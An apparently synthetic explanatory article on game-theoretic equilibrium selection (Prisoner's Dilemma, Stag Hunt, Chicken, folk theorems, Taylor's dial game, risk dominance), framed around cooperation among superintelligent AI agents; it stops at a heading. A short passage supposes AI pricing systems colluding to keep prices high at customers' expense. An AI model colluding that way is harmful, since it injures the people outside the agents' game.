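# Selecting a Cooperative Nash Equilibrium Among Superintelligent Agents

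## Nash equilibrium and why one game can have several

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Many of these situations have more than one stable pattern of behaviour. Drivers can all keep to the left or all keep to the right. Depositors can all leave their money in a bank, or they can all rush to withdraw it, since once a rush starts, each of them does better by joining. A stable pattern can therefore be very bad for everyone in it. Equilibrium selection is whatever process determines which stable pattern the participants end up in, whether that is reasoning, habit, learning, an imposed rule or luck.

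The problem matters for artificial intelligence because highly capable AI systems may deal with one another in situations like this, with high stakes. Even superintelligent agents, AI systems that far surpass humans in nearly every kind of thinking, would not necessarily find the good equilibrium easily, because each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

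The standard definitions come from Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). A finite game has a set of players, each with a finite list of pure strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' strategies. A pure strategy is a complete plan of action. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and its payoff is the probability-weighted average of the payoffs from the possible outcomes. Payoffs measure everything a player cares about. If a player is kind, her payoffs already reflect it, so her kindness is not a further reason to expect a better outcome.

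A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against the particular strategies the others have chosen. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which every strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own. A set of strategies can be an equilibrium even if all the players might prefer to change their strategies together.

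Nash called a game "non-cooperative" when each participant acts independently, with no coalitions and no umpire to enforce a deal. The term can mislead, because players in such a game may still reach an outcome that suits them all. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, a research agenda on cooperation between advanced AI systems, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) call the vocabulary confusing but work mainly with non-cooperative theory, because they want to know when cooperation can arise without an enforcer.

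Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, as long as players may use mixed strategies. For any set of strategies, one per player, he defined an adjusted set in which each player shifts some probability toward the pure strategies that would give a higher payoff than the current mixture. This adjustment is continuous and meets the other conditions of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, so it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. In that set, no player can get a higher payoff by changing only their own strategy, which makes it an equilibrium. The adjustment is a device for the proof, not a description of how real players behave. The proof also puts no useful limit on the number of equilibria a game can have.

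Pareto efficiency and minimax values help in judging an equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes some player better off without making another worse off. A player's minimax value is the payoff she can still secure when all the others act to make that payoff as low as possible. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe it informally as what she would get if everyone else conspired to make her miserable. No equilibrium can give a player less than her minimax value, because in equilibrium she is making her best response, and a best response earns at least that much whatever the others do.

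### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore the best response to any strategy, and putting any probability on cooperation lowers her expected payoff, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even with mixed strategies. It gives each player 1, which is also their minimax value, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. Of the four outcomes in the table, only mutual defection is not Pareto efficient. Nash's paper includes an example with the same structure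 and payoffs of 10, 1, −1 and −10.

This game has only one equilibrium, and it is bad for both players. Two players who understand the game perfectly will both defect, at least if each treats the other's choice as independent of their own. (Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that decision theorists dispute this assumption for players who are copies of each other.) Better reasoning about which equilibrium to play cannot help, because there is no other to choose. The game has to change so that it has other equilibria, and repeating it can do this. By the folk theorem, almost any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax value can be an equilibrium if the same players keep meeting and care enough about the future.

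### The Stag Hunt

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Rousseau, two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag or hare. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt* (2001), gave each hunter 4 for a stag they bring down together, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for a hare, which either can catch without help. Stag is the best response to stag, and hare is the best response to hare, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium. It is a cooperative equilibrium, meaning that its outcome is jointly better for the players than those of the other equilibria they could have played.

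The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability p, hunting stag pays 4p on average and hunting hare pays 3, so the two are equal when p is 3/4. When each hunter chooses stag with probability 3/4, neither can gain by changing strategy. Each then averages 3, the same as from always hunting hare. This is also the minimax value, because a hostile partner can spoil the stag hunt but cannot reduce the payoff from hare.

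The figure of 3/4 is also the confidence a player needs in the other before stag becomes the better choice. According to Skyrms, individual rationality and mutual benefit conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas in the Stag Hunt the rational choice depends on what a player believes about the other. A pessimist rationally hunts hare, and so does a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either, since stag then pays only 2 on average. This makes hare the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. Skyrms concluded that rational players can coordinate on the stag but need some trust to do it. He found the same structure in David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat, who get nowhere unless both row.

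### Chicken

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two drivers head toward each other. If one swerves, the other's best response is to drive straight, which yields 7 instead of 6. If one drives straight, the other's best response is to swerve, which yields 2 instead of 0. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, one for each driver who might swerve, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In either equilibrium, the driver who swerves gets her minimax value of 2.

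In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. If the other driver swerves with probability q, the expected payoff is 6q + 2(1 − q) from swerving and 7q from driving straight, and these are equal at q = 2/3. Each driver then averages 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash one time in nine. Compared with a pure equilibrium, the driver who would have gone straight does worse and the one who would have swerved does better, so the drivers still disagree about which equilibrium to play. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that respects the game's symmetries, and in Chicken this is the mixed one. Both pure equilibria treat the two drivers differently even though their positions are identical, and nothing in the table indicates which driver should swerve.

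Both drivers swerving, which gives each of them 6, is not an equilibrium, because either would gain by driving on while the other swerved. Many people would still pick that outcome for the pair.

Communication helps more in the Stag Hunt than in Chicken. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) observes that if one hunter announces "stag" and the other believes it, both have a reason to hunt stag. In Chicken, if one driver announces "straight", the other has a strong incentive to pretend not to have heard. The remedy therefore depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players need new equilibria. The Stag Hunt already has a good equilibrium, and the players need only become confident enough that they will both play it. In Chicken, the players need to settle on one equilibrium but each prefers a different one, so they face a bargaining problem as well as a coordination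 problem.

### Playing different equilibria at once

In some games, a rational player can simply compute any Nash equilibrium and play her part in it. This works in two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses, because all equilibria have the same payoffs and players can take their strategies from different equilibria and still end up in equilibrium. Nash called this second property interchangeability, and he called a game "solvable" only if its equilibria have it.

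In the Stag Hunt and Chicken, players who follow different equilibria can fail to reach one. A hunter who goes for the stag while the other hunts hare gets nothing. If two drivers each follow the equilibrium they prefer, both drive straight on and crash, which is the worst outcome in the table. If each instead follows the equilibrium the other prefers, both swerve and do rather well, so a mismatch need not be a disaster, but no equilibrium protects them from one. Players who each toss a coin to choose which pure equilibrium to follow average 3.75 in Chicken, less than the mixed equilibrium gives, and 2.5 in the Stag Hunt, less than either could have had by hunting hare.

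A game can have several equilibria even when the players' interests do not conflict. One of Nash's unsolvable examples gives both players 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not. It has two equally good equilibria, and a player who knows this still does not know which choice to make. Another of his examples has two pure equilibria, one paying the players 1 and 2 and the other paying them 2 and 1, much as in Chicken. Nash noted that "empirical tests" showed a tendency toward one of them, but this is an observation about how people behave and does not follow from his definition of equilibrium.

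Conitzer and Oesterheld worry about this failure. If each AI system follows an equilibrium that is a little better for itself than for the others, they write, the resulting play "may be neither an equilibrium nor a particularly good outcome". In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on preventing destructive conflict between AI systems, Clifton (2020) writes that players in Chicken may crash either because they are in the mixed equilibrium or because they selected their equilibria without coordinating. Many of the best-known successes of game-playing AI, in chess, Go and two-player poker, came in two-player zero-sum games, where this difficulty cannot arise, so they are weak evidence that a system could handle it.

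Mailath (1998) distinguishes the question of whether agents play a Nash equilibrium from the question of which one they play. The mismatches above show how closely the two are connected. By definition, each player in a Nash equilibrium is responding to what the others actually do, so, as Dafoe and colleagues note, the concept assumes that everyone predicts the others correctly. Players already in an equilibrium can get these predictions from experience, but players who have not yet reached one, or who want to move from a bad one to a good one, need another source.

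### Idealised agents

Game theorists mostly study idealised agents that reason without error or effort. Such an agent knows its own payoffs, draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, and always chooses a best response to what it expects others to do. Humans are not much like this, but there is reason to think superintelligent agents would be closer. An agent that loses payoff through faulty reasoning has a motive to correct the fault, and a capable enough agent would also have the means. Dafoe and colleagues list "closer adherence to principles of rational decision-making" among the ways dealings between machines may differ from those between people.

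This modelling choice may turn out to be a poor one. Clifton warns that powerful AI systems, or the people who operate them, may not fit the model of a rational agent, because training may leave a system with heuristics that no utility function captures well, and a human may remain part of the decision. Unlimited computation is also a strong assumption. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite results showing that finding even one Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is PPAD-complete, which computer scientists take to mean that no fast general method exists. Finding the best equilibrium is NP-hard, which is harder still as far as anyone knows. In a large enough game, even a superintelligent agent would have to approximate.

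The idealisation remains useful because it isolates the part of the problem that intelligence alone might solve, which is smaller than one might expect. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) assumed that all players maximise expected utility and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He also assumed a common prior, so that any difference between the players' beliefs comes from a difference in their information. He showed that the outcome must then be a correlated equilibrium, in which players receive private recommendations and none can gain by ignoring theirs while the others follow theirs. A traffic light at a crossroads is an example. Since every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, Aumann's assumptions do not rule out any equilibrium of the Stag Hunt or Chicken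 and, if anything, add more candidates.

### Cooperative for the agents, benign for humans

So far, "good" has meant good for the players. That is not enough for people who live alongside superintelligent agents, because they may not be players. An equilibrium is benign if its outcome is acceptable to everyone it affects, including humans, so a cooperative equilibrium is not necessarily benign.

Pricing is the plainest case of cooperation that harms outsiders. Suppose two firms let AI systems set their prices, so that "cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma table means keeping prices high and "defect" means undercutting. If the systems sustain cooperation, each firm earns 3 instead of 1, and customers, who are not players in the game, pay higher prices. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention this kind of collusion as a case where nobody outside the firms wants the AI systems to cooperate, and they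 add that some proposals for AI safety rely on AI systems competing with each other. Dafoe and colleagues argue more generally that skill at cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate but may harm anyone they exclude. Their examples include reputation systems that let criminals trust one another and bidders who collude in an auction.

Failures of cooperation can hurt outsiders just as badly. Conitzer and Oesterheld construct a game in which two AI agents jointly provide a service and each picks a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the worse part, and humans care only about the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is the worse one, or 2 if the parts are equal. At 7 and 7 each agent gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, after which the other does best to drop to 5, and they keep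 undercutting each other until they reach 0. The only equilibrium is 0 and 0, where each agent gets 2 and the humans get nothing. The result still holds if one adds more quality levels, which can make the bonus as small as one likes relative to the whole scale. Humans could thus build two agents that each want almost exactly what humans want, and still get the worst possible service.

Humans would want the agents to cooperate in the quality game but not in the pricing game. Whether humans should welcome cooperation among agents therefore depends on whose payoffs the agents' game includes and how much the agents' gains harm everyone else.

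If several superintelligent agents face a game with many equilibria, some good for all of them and some very bad, would reasoning, learning or knowledge of one another lead them to a cooperative one? Could a designer, meaning whoever builds the agents or sets the rules before play begins, make sure that they reach one? Could several designers with different aims do the same? And if the agents do reach a cooperative equilibrium, will it also be benign?

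## How repeated play turns almost any outcome into an equilibrium

Cooperation is not an equilibrium in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can be when the game is repeated, because each player can base her later moves on what the other did earlier. Unfortunately, the same mechanism can support very bad outcomes, even when the single-round game has only one equilibrium and it is the best possible outcome.

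### Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the two players repeat the game with the same payoffs and no known last round. A strategy now has to specify a move for every possible history of play. Each player multiplies next round's payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, the payoff of the round after that by δ², and so on. A low δ can mean a player is impatient or that the game may well end before the next round.

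Consider the strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever, which game theorists call "grim trigger". If both players follow it, each gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A player who values the next round at least half as much as this one has no reason to defect. No other punishment could lower this threshold, because mutual defection already holds a player to her minimax value of 1.

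There are many other equilibria. Defecting in every round remains one, however patient the players are. The players could also take turns defecting while the other cooperates, which gives each of them about 2.5 a round. This is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.25, because the player whose turn it is to lose gives up 1 now and expects 5 in the next round. Or one player could cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round. Patient players then average about 1.5 and 4 respectively. The exploited player accepts this if δ is about 0.85 or more, because the alternative is 1 a round.

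If the players knew which round was last, however, both would defect in it. Neither would then lose any later cooperation by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, point out that anecdotes and experiments nonetheless suggest that people often cooperate when the number of rounds is large but finite. The reasoning also fails when a single round has several equilibria, because players can then reward or punish each other near the end by choosing which one to play.

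### The folk theorem

The folk theorem generalises these examples. It got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, well before anyone published a full account. It applies to payoffs that meet two conditions. They must be feasible, meaning that the players can produce them by playing some combination of moves or by mixing several combinations over time. And they must give every player more than her minimax value. If players discount the future little enough, any such payoffs are the average payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. (A similar theorem holds for programs that can read each other's code, even if they play only once.)

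The equilibrium starts from a plan that produces the desired payoffs, such as the unfair alternation above. Everyone follows the plan and watches the others. If one player deviates, the rest switch permanently to strategies that hold her to her minimax value. Deviating can gain her only a limited amount in one round and lowers her payoff in every later round, so for δ close enough to 1 she does not gain overall. If several players deviate in the same round, Fudenberg and Maskin have everyone ignore it, because a Nash equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by deviating alone.

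Deviations are easy to detect if everyone sees every move. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) studied players who see only a public outcome that depends partly on chance, as when firms see a market price but not each other's sales. They still proved a folk theorem. It mainly requires that, for some combinations of moves, deviations by different players make different outcomes likely, so that players can work out over time whom to punish.

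### Punishments that players would actually carry out

Punishing someone forever may hurt the punishers too, so they might prefer not to do it once the deviation has happened. Nash equilibrium allows such empty threats because nobody has to carry them out as long as everyone follows the plan. Subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept, rules them out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every possible history onward, including histories in which somebody has already deviated.

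Grim trigger passes this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single round, so neither player can gain by refusing to punish. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, credit Friedman (1971) with perhaps the first theorem of this type. In Friedman's theorem, players can use the same kind of threat, a return to some single-round equilibrium, to sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than that equilibrium.

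Harsher punishments are harder to make credible. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which the punisher loses 2 a round while the deviator gets 0. The other player would have to threaten her with a longer punishment to make her go through with it, and he would carry out that punishment only under threat of a still longer one. This eventually fails because players discount very distant rounds too heavily. In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, each minimaxes the other for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, and then they return to the plan. If either deviates during the punishment, the count starts again. Deviating then would only postpone the return to better payoffs, so neither does it. This supports every feasible outcome in which both players get more than their minimax values.

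With three or more players, it may be impossible to minimax everyone at once, so players who carry out a punishment need a later reward that does not also benefit the player they punished. Fudenberg and Maskin ensured that such rewards exist by assuming that the set of feasible payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. Abreu and colleagues showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that become identical after a change of zero point and unit.

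This condition matters in one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, where three players each choose between two options, and all get 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two of them can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives an average below 1/4. Whatever the players plan for a round, at least one of them has a move that gives her an expected payoff of 1/4 or more in that round, and the play that follows cannot give her less than the worst equilibrium does. If the worst equilibrium gave less than 1/4, she would therefore deviate from it. The players' common interests thus rule out some outcomes that the simple version of the theorem would allow.

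### A hundred dials

Common interests do not always give this protection. In *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, Jessica Taylor (jessicata, 2023) imagined a hundred prisoners in cages, each with a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in every cage, in degrees Celsius, is the average of the hundred settings. The heat does no lasting damage, so nobody escapes by dying, and each prisoner's payoff in a round is the negative of the temperature. Whatever the others do, a prisoner can cool her cage by turning down her own dial. A single round therefore has exactly one equilibrium, with every dial at 30, which is also the best possible outcome for everyone.

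Suppose the rounds repeat and everyone sets their dial to a required setting, which is 99 in the first round. If anyone sets a dial below the required setting, it rises to 100 in the next round; otherwise the next round's required setting is 99.

A prisoner who turns her dial to 30 while the others stay at 99 lowers the average to (99 × 99 + 30)/100 = 98.31, which is 0.69 degrees better for her than 99. In the next round everyone, including her, sets 100, which is 1 degree worse for her than 99. She therefore doesn't benefit from deviating if δ is at least 0.69.

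During a punishment round, the other 99 dials are set to 100. If a player sets hers to 30, the average falls to 99.3 and she gains 0.70 degrees, but the next round is then played at 100 instead of 99. This does not pay if δ is at least 0.70. Turning a dial up only adds heat. No single deviation pays in either kind of round, which is enough to rule out longer series of deviations by one player. The rule is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium for every δ of at least 0.70, and it keeps the temperature at 99 degrees even though all 100 players want it cooler.

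The general theorems for three or more players do not cover this game, because all the prisoners have identical payoffs. *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games* (Yoon, 2003) explains a corrected minimax value, due to Wen, that does apply. When players have identical payoffs, this "effective" minimax value is the lowest payoff that any combination of moves can give once the player who can improve it most has changed her move. In the three-player matching game, the correction raises the minimax value from 0 to 1/4. In the dial game it makes no difference. The worst combination has every dial at 100, and one prisoner can lower the temperature to 99.3 degrees by turning hers to 30. That is also the highest temperature the others can force on a prisoner who keeps her own dial at 30. Sufficiently patient prisoners therefore have a subgame perfect equilibrium at every average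 temperature from 30 up to just below 99.3.

### Why would anyone punish a prisoner for cooling the room?

In the equilibrium, a prisoner has a selfish reason to join in punishing someone who was helping her, although many readers of Taylor's post objected that nobody would do this. Joining in is her best response because she expects the others to set 100 whatever she does, and expects another round of 100 if she refuses.

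Whether the equilibrium is subgame perfect depends on the punishment rule. In a follow-up post, *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, the prisoners respond to a deviation by setting their dials to 100 forever. This is a Nash equilibrium if the players are patient, but it is not subgame perfect. Once the punishment begins, a prisoner can turn her dial down and gain 0.7 degrees in every round, and the others have no further penalty to apply. One reader concluded that no rule for punishing non-punishers could repair the example, since punishment cannot push anyone above 99.3. Taylor's one-round version does repair it, because the prisoners always have the return to 99 to lose.

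Another complaint was that real people would never arrive at such a rule. That may well be right, but it does not contradict the theorem, because players may have no likely path into an equilibrium even if none of them would leave it once there. One reader of *Explaining* simulated agents that started at random among four strategies (always 30, always 100, a random setting, and the punishing rule) and tended to switch to strategies that had earned more. In all ten runs, every agent ended at 30 within 10,000 steps. This is mild evidence that the bad equilibrium is hard to reach from a mixed start. It does not show how long a population already at 99 degrees would stay there, a question another reader asked in reply.

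### How many prisoners it takes to leave

A more damaging objection is that a group can gain by deviating together. Suppose two prisoners keep their dials at 30 whatever happens. The other 98 set theirs to 100 in every round after the first, so the average is 98.6. Everyone, including the two who deviated, is permanently better off than at 99.

A strong equilibrium is one in which no group of players, of any size, can change strategies together so that all its members gain. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, describes his earlier work on the strong equilibria of repeated games. *Refinements of the β-core and the strong equilibrium and the Aumann proposition* (1988) summarises his theorem as showing that these equilibria correspond to the "β-core" of the single round. The β-core consists of the outcomes that no group can improve on for all its members if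 the players outside the group do their best to stop it. In the dial game, all hundred prisoners together can always reach 30, with nobody outside the group to stop them, so only the outcome at 30 is in the β-core.

Strong equilibrium does not solve the selection problem in general, because some games have no strong equilibrium and others have several. The single-round Prisoner's Dilemma has none, since both players would gain by leaving mutual defection together. When the game repeats, Aumann's condition keeps only Pareto efficient outcomes, but these range from one that gives the first player 13/3 and the second 1 to the reverse. Both pure equilibria of Chicken are also strong. In either case, the players can still disagree over how to divide the gains.

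It also assumes that a group can organise itself. Consider two prisoners deciding separately whether to rebel permanently, while the other 98 follow the rule. In the long run the temperature is 99 if neither rebels, 99.3 if only one does, and 98.6 if both do. This is a small Stag Hunt. If the other prisoner rebels, joining her lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees; if she does not, rebelling raises it by 0.3. A patient prisoner should therefore rebel if she thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the other will, whereas Skyrms's stag hunters needed 75%. The equilibrium at 99 is fragile because the two prisoners need so little trust in each other to break it.

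Equilibria at lower temperatures are harder to break. If the rule replaces 99 with some lower temperature t and keeps the punishment at 100, then k prisoners who hold their dials at 30 for good bring the temperature to 100 − 0.7k. Patient rebels gain only if this is below t, which requires k to be more than (100 − t)/0.7. A lone prisoner is also easier to deter. She gains at most 0.7 degrees in the round when she deviates, and the next round is 100 − t degrees hotter, so any δ of at least 0.7/(100 − t) is enough.

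| Required temperature | Smallest δ that sustains it | Permanent rebels needed before they gain |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 90 | 0.07 | 15 |
| 80 | 0.035 | 29 |
| 60 | 0.018 | 58 |
| 40 | 0.012 | 86 |

Moderately bad equilibria are a more serious worry than the most extreme one. At 60 degrees, which is still unbearable, a majority of the prisoners would have to rebel together, and even very impatient prisoners would obey.

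These counts assume that everyone outside the group keeps following the rule, but *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, another post about the game, points out that they might not. One prisoner who sets 30 forever triggers the punishment in every round, so the others have nothing further to fear and each gains 0.7 degrees by turning her own dial down. If they realise that the first rebel will not give in, the arrangement collapses, at 60 as well as at 99. The post proposes a more robust rule, in which the required setting starts at 99 − m and rises the next round by one degree for each deviator, up to 100. With m = 10 the prisoners live at 89 degrees, and one stubborn rebel raises the requirement only to 90. Each prisoner who joined her would raise it further, so the others still have a reason to comply. The post estimates that larger steps become necessary at around m = 30, because with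 30 rebels a one-degree rise among the remaining 70 heats the room by only about as much as one more dial turned down would cool it.

### Moving one at a time

The dial game's bad equilibria also depend on everyone moving at once. Suppose the prisoners take turns, and each dial stays where it is until its owner's next turn. If all the dials are at 30, the prisoner whose turn it is can leave hers alone. She then gets the best possible payoff for that round and passes the same position to the next prisoner, whose interests are identical. Let w be the worst average payoff that any subgame perfect equilibrium could give from this position. She secures at least a weighted average of the best payoff and w by leaving her dial alone, so w must be at least that average, which is possible only if w equals the best payoff. Once all the dials are at 30, they therefore stay there. A prisoner who finds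 the other 99 dials at 30 will turn hers down too, and by backward induction, a patient enough prisoner will turn down the first.

*Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1997) proves that when all players have the same payoffs and only one can move at a time, sufficiently patient players have a single subgame perfect equilibrium payoff, which is the best one. Yoon gives a two-player example with common payoffs from 0 to 3, in which equilibrium payoffs can be as low as about 2 when the players move at the same time, but can only be 3 when they alternate.

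The players' interests do not have to be exactly the same. Matsui and Lagunoff (2001), in *Are "Anti-Folk Theorems" in repeated games nongeneric?*, found that for a fixed δ close to 1, every equilibrium of every game sufficiently near a pure coordination game gives almost the best payoff. But if one fixes a game in which no two players have equivalent payoffs and then makes the players more and more patient, Yoon's version of the folk theorem applies and the bad equilibria come back, even when the players take turns. Whether agents with nearly identical goals avoid these equilibria therefore depends on whether their remaining differences are small relative to their impatience, so extremely patient agents would need to be extremely similar.

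Doubts about the other player can also narrow the set of equilibria. In *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, Aumann and Sorin (1989) studied repeated games in which one outcome is best for both players. If each player gives a small probability to the other being an automaton that follows a fixed strategy and remembers only a limited number of rounds, all the pure-strategy equilibria give close to the best payoff. But for long finite games, Fudenberg and Maskin could support any outcome that the folk theorem allows by choosing what kind of irrationality the players suspect in each other, however small the probability the players give it. A little doubt therefore helps if it is the right kind, and one would need a reason to expect superintelligent agents to have that kind.

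### What costly punishment adds

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player punishes by withdrawing cooperation, which doesn't lower the punisher's own payoff once the other player is defecting. Suppose each player can also give up 1 in any round to reduce the other's payoff by 4. Nobody would do this in a one-round game, but players can threaten to do it in the repeated game. An opponent who defects and also uses this option holds a player to at most 1 − 4 = −3, so her minimax value falls from 1 to −3.

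The players can now get stuck in outcomes that were impossible before. Suppose that in every round both cooperate but also harm each other. Each gets 3 from cooperation, loses 1 by harming the other and loses 4 from being harmed, for a total of −2. This is feasible and above −3, so by Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player theorem it is a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome for patient enough players. Each keeps harming the other because stopping would lead to something worse. The best outcomes are no better than before. Taylor makes the general point in her post, where one character realises that a punishment option makes more bad equilibria possible without adding good ones.

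That is correct for patient players, who could already sustain mutual cooperation by threatening to defect. Less patient players can benefit from the harsher punishment. If a defector gets 5 once and −3 in every later round, cooperation is a Nash equilibrium for δ of at least (5 − 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.25, instead of 0.5. Giving agents the means to hurt each other is therefore a risk that makes sense only if the designer cannot make them patient enough to cooperate without it. Human groups use costly punishment to support cooperation, but sometimes also use it against the people who cooperate most. Highly patient superintelligent agents would have little need for it in a game like this one.

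### Could harmful equilibria dominate?

The loose claim that harmful equilibria dominate the possibilities, which one might make after seeing the dial game, is hard to assess. Rasmusen (1992) noted that even stating the folk theorem precisely requires first defining "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium".

The simplest way to estimate what share of equilibria are good is to compare ranges of payoffs. Equilibrium temperatures in the dial game run from 30 to 99.3. If temperatures below 40 count as tolerable, they make up 10/69.3, or about 14%, of that range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pairs of average payoffs that the folk theorem allows form a region when plotted with one player's payoff on each axis. Both players get at least 2 in exactly a quarter of this region. The Pareto efficient pairs lie along its edge and have no area, so by this measure almost every equilibrium is inefficient.

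But treating length or area as a probability assumes that all outcomes are equally likely, and nothing in the theory suggests that, so the 14% can't be read as the chance of a tolerable outcome. Counting strategies instead of payoffs doesn't help, because infinitely many strategies lead to the same temperature, differing in how long punishments last or how players respond to a second offence, and there is no natural way to weight them. Counting also ignores how easily players could leave an equilibrium. Two players are enough to break the one at 99 degrees, while no group wants to leave the one at 30.

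"Dominate" could also mean that agents are likely to end up in a harmful equilibrium. This is the meaning that matters to anyone who has to live with the result. The folk theorem provides no evidence about this likelihood, because it shows which outcomes could persist but doesn't describe how play begins. Estimating the probability requires assumptions about what the agents believe about each other at the start, how they revise those beliefs, and whether they can talk or act as a group.

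## Whether perfect reasoning singles out one equilibrium

Perfect reasoning does not guarantee that superintelligent agents will play the best equilibrium, even if they all know which one it is. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter may expect the other to hunt hare because he expects her to hunt hare, and so on. Hunting hare is then her best response, and no step in this chain of expectations is a mistake.

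Game theorists call a choice rationalizable if a player can defend it as a best response to choices that the others could defend in the same way. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection is rationalizable, but in Chicken and the Stag Hunt, both choices are. Selecting an equilibrium in the Stag Hunt therefore takes some principle beyond rationality, and the players have to expect each other to use it.

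### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten proposed payoff dominance and risk dominance as principles for choosing among equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Risk dominance depends on what players would lose by deviating. In a game with two players and two choices each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone.

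In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who deviates from the stag equilibrium loses 4 − 3 = 1, so the product of the two hunters' losses is 1. A hunter who deviates from the hare equilibrium loses 3 − 0 = 3, so the product is 9. Hare is therefore risk-dominant, although stag is payoff-dominant. In Chicken, neither principle selects an equilibrium. In each pure equilibrium, the driver who should swerve loses 2 by deviating and the other loses 1, so both equilibria have a product of 2, and neither is better for both drivers.

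Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when it conflicts with risk dominance. Harsanyi later changed his mind. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes him as writing in 1995 that he would now use only risk dominance. This implies that ideally rational players would hunt hare in a stag hunt where the two criteria conflict.

### Slight doubt about the payoffs

Suppose the hunters do not know exactly what a hare is worth. Each makes a private estimate equal to the true value plus a small random error. A stag is still worth 4 to each if they hunt it together and 0 to a hunter who tries alone. The hunters think it unlikely but possible that a hare is worth more than 4 or less than 0.

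A hunter whose estimate is well above 4 hunts hare whatever she expects the other to do. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 4 thinks the other's estimate is as likely to be above hers as below it, so she thinks there is at least a 50% chance that he hunts hare. Stag is then worth at most 2 to her, and she hunts hare too. The same argument then applies to slightly lower estimates, one step at a time, down to 2. It also works upward from the other end. A hunter who thinks a hare is worth less than nothing hunts stag, so one whose estimate is 0 gives stag at least an even chance of success and hunts it too. The argument then applies to slightly higher estimates, again up to 2.

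Hare is therefore the only rationalizable choice if a hunter's estimate is above 2, and stag is the only one if it is below. When a hare is worth 3, both hunt hare, even though both know the payoffs almost exactly and would prefer the stag. Game theorists call this kind of model a global game. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved that in any game with two players and two choices each, the players must make the risk-dominant choice as the errors shrink to nothing, so more accurate private estimates don't help the hunters.

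Larger groups do worse. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) applies the same approach to any number of hunters. If the errors are small, a hunter who is indifferent between stag and hare thinks it equally likely that any number of the others, from none to all, will hunt stag with her. If ten hunters are all needed to catch the stag, she gives success a probability of 1/10, so hunting stag has an expected payoff of 0.4. The group would hunt stag only if a hare were worth less than 0.4.

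### Beliefs about beliefs

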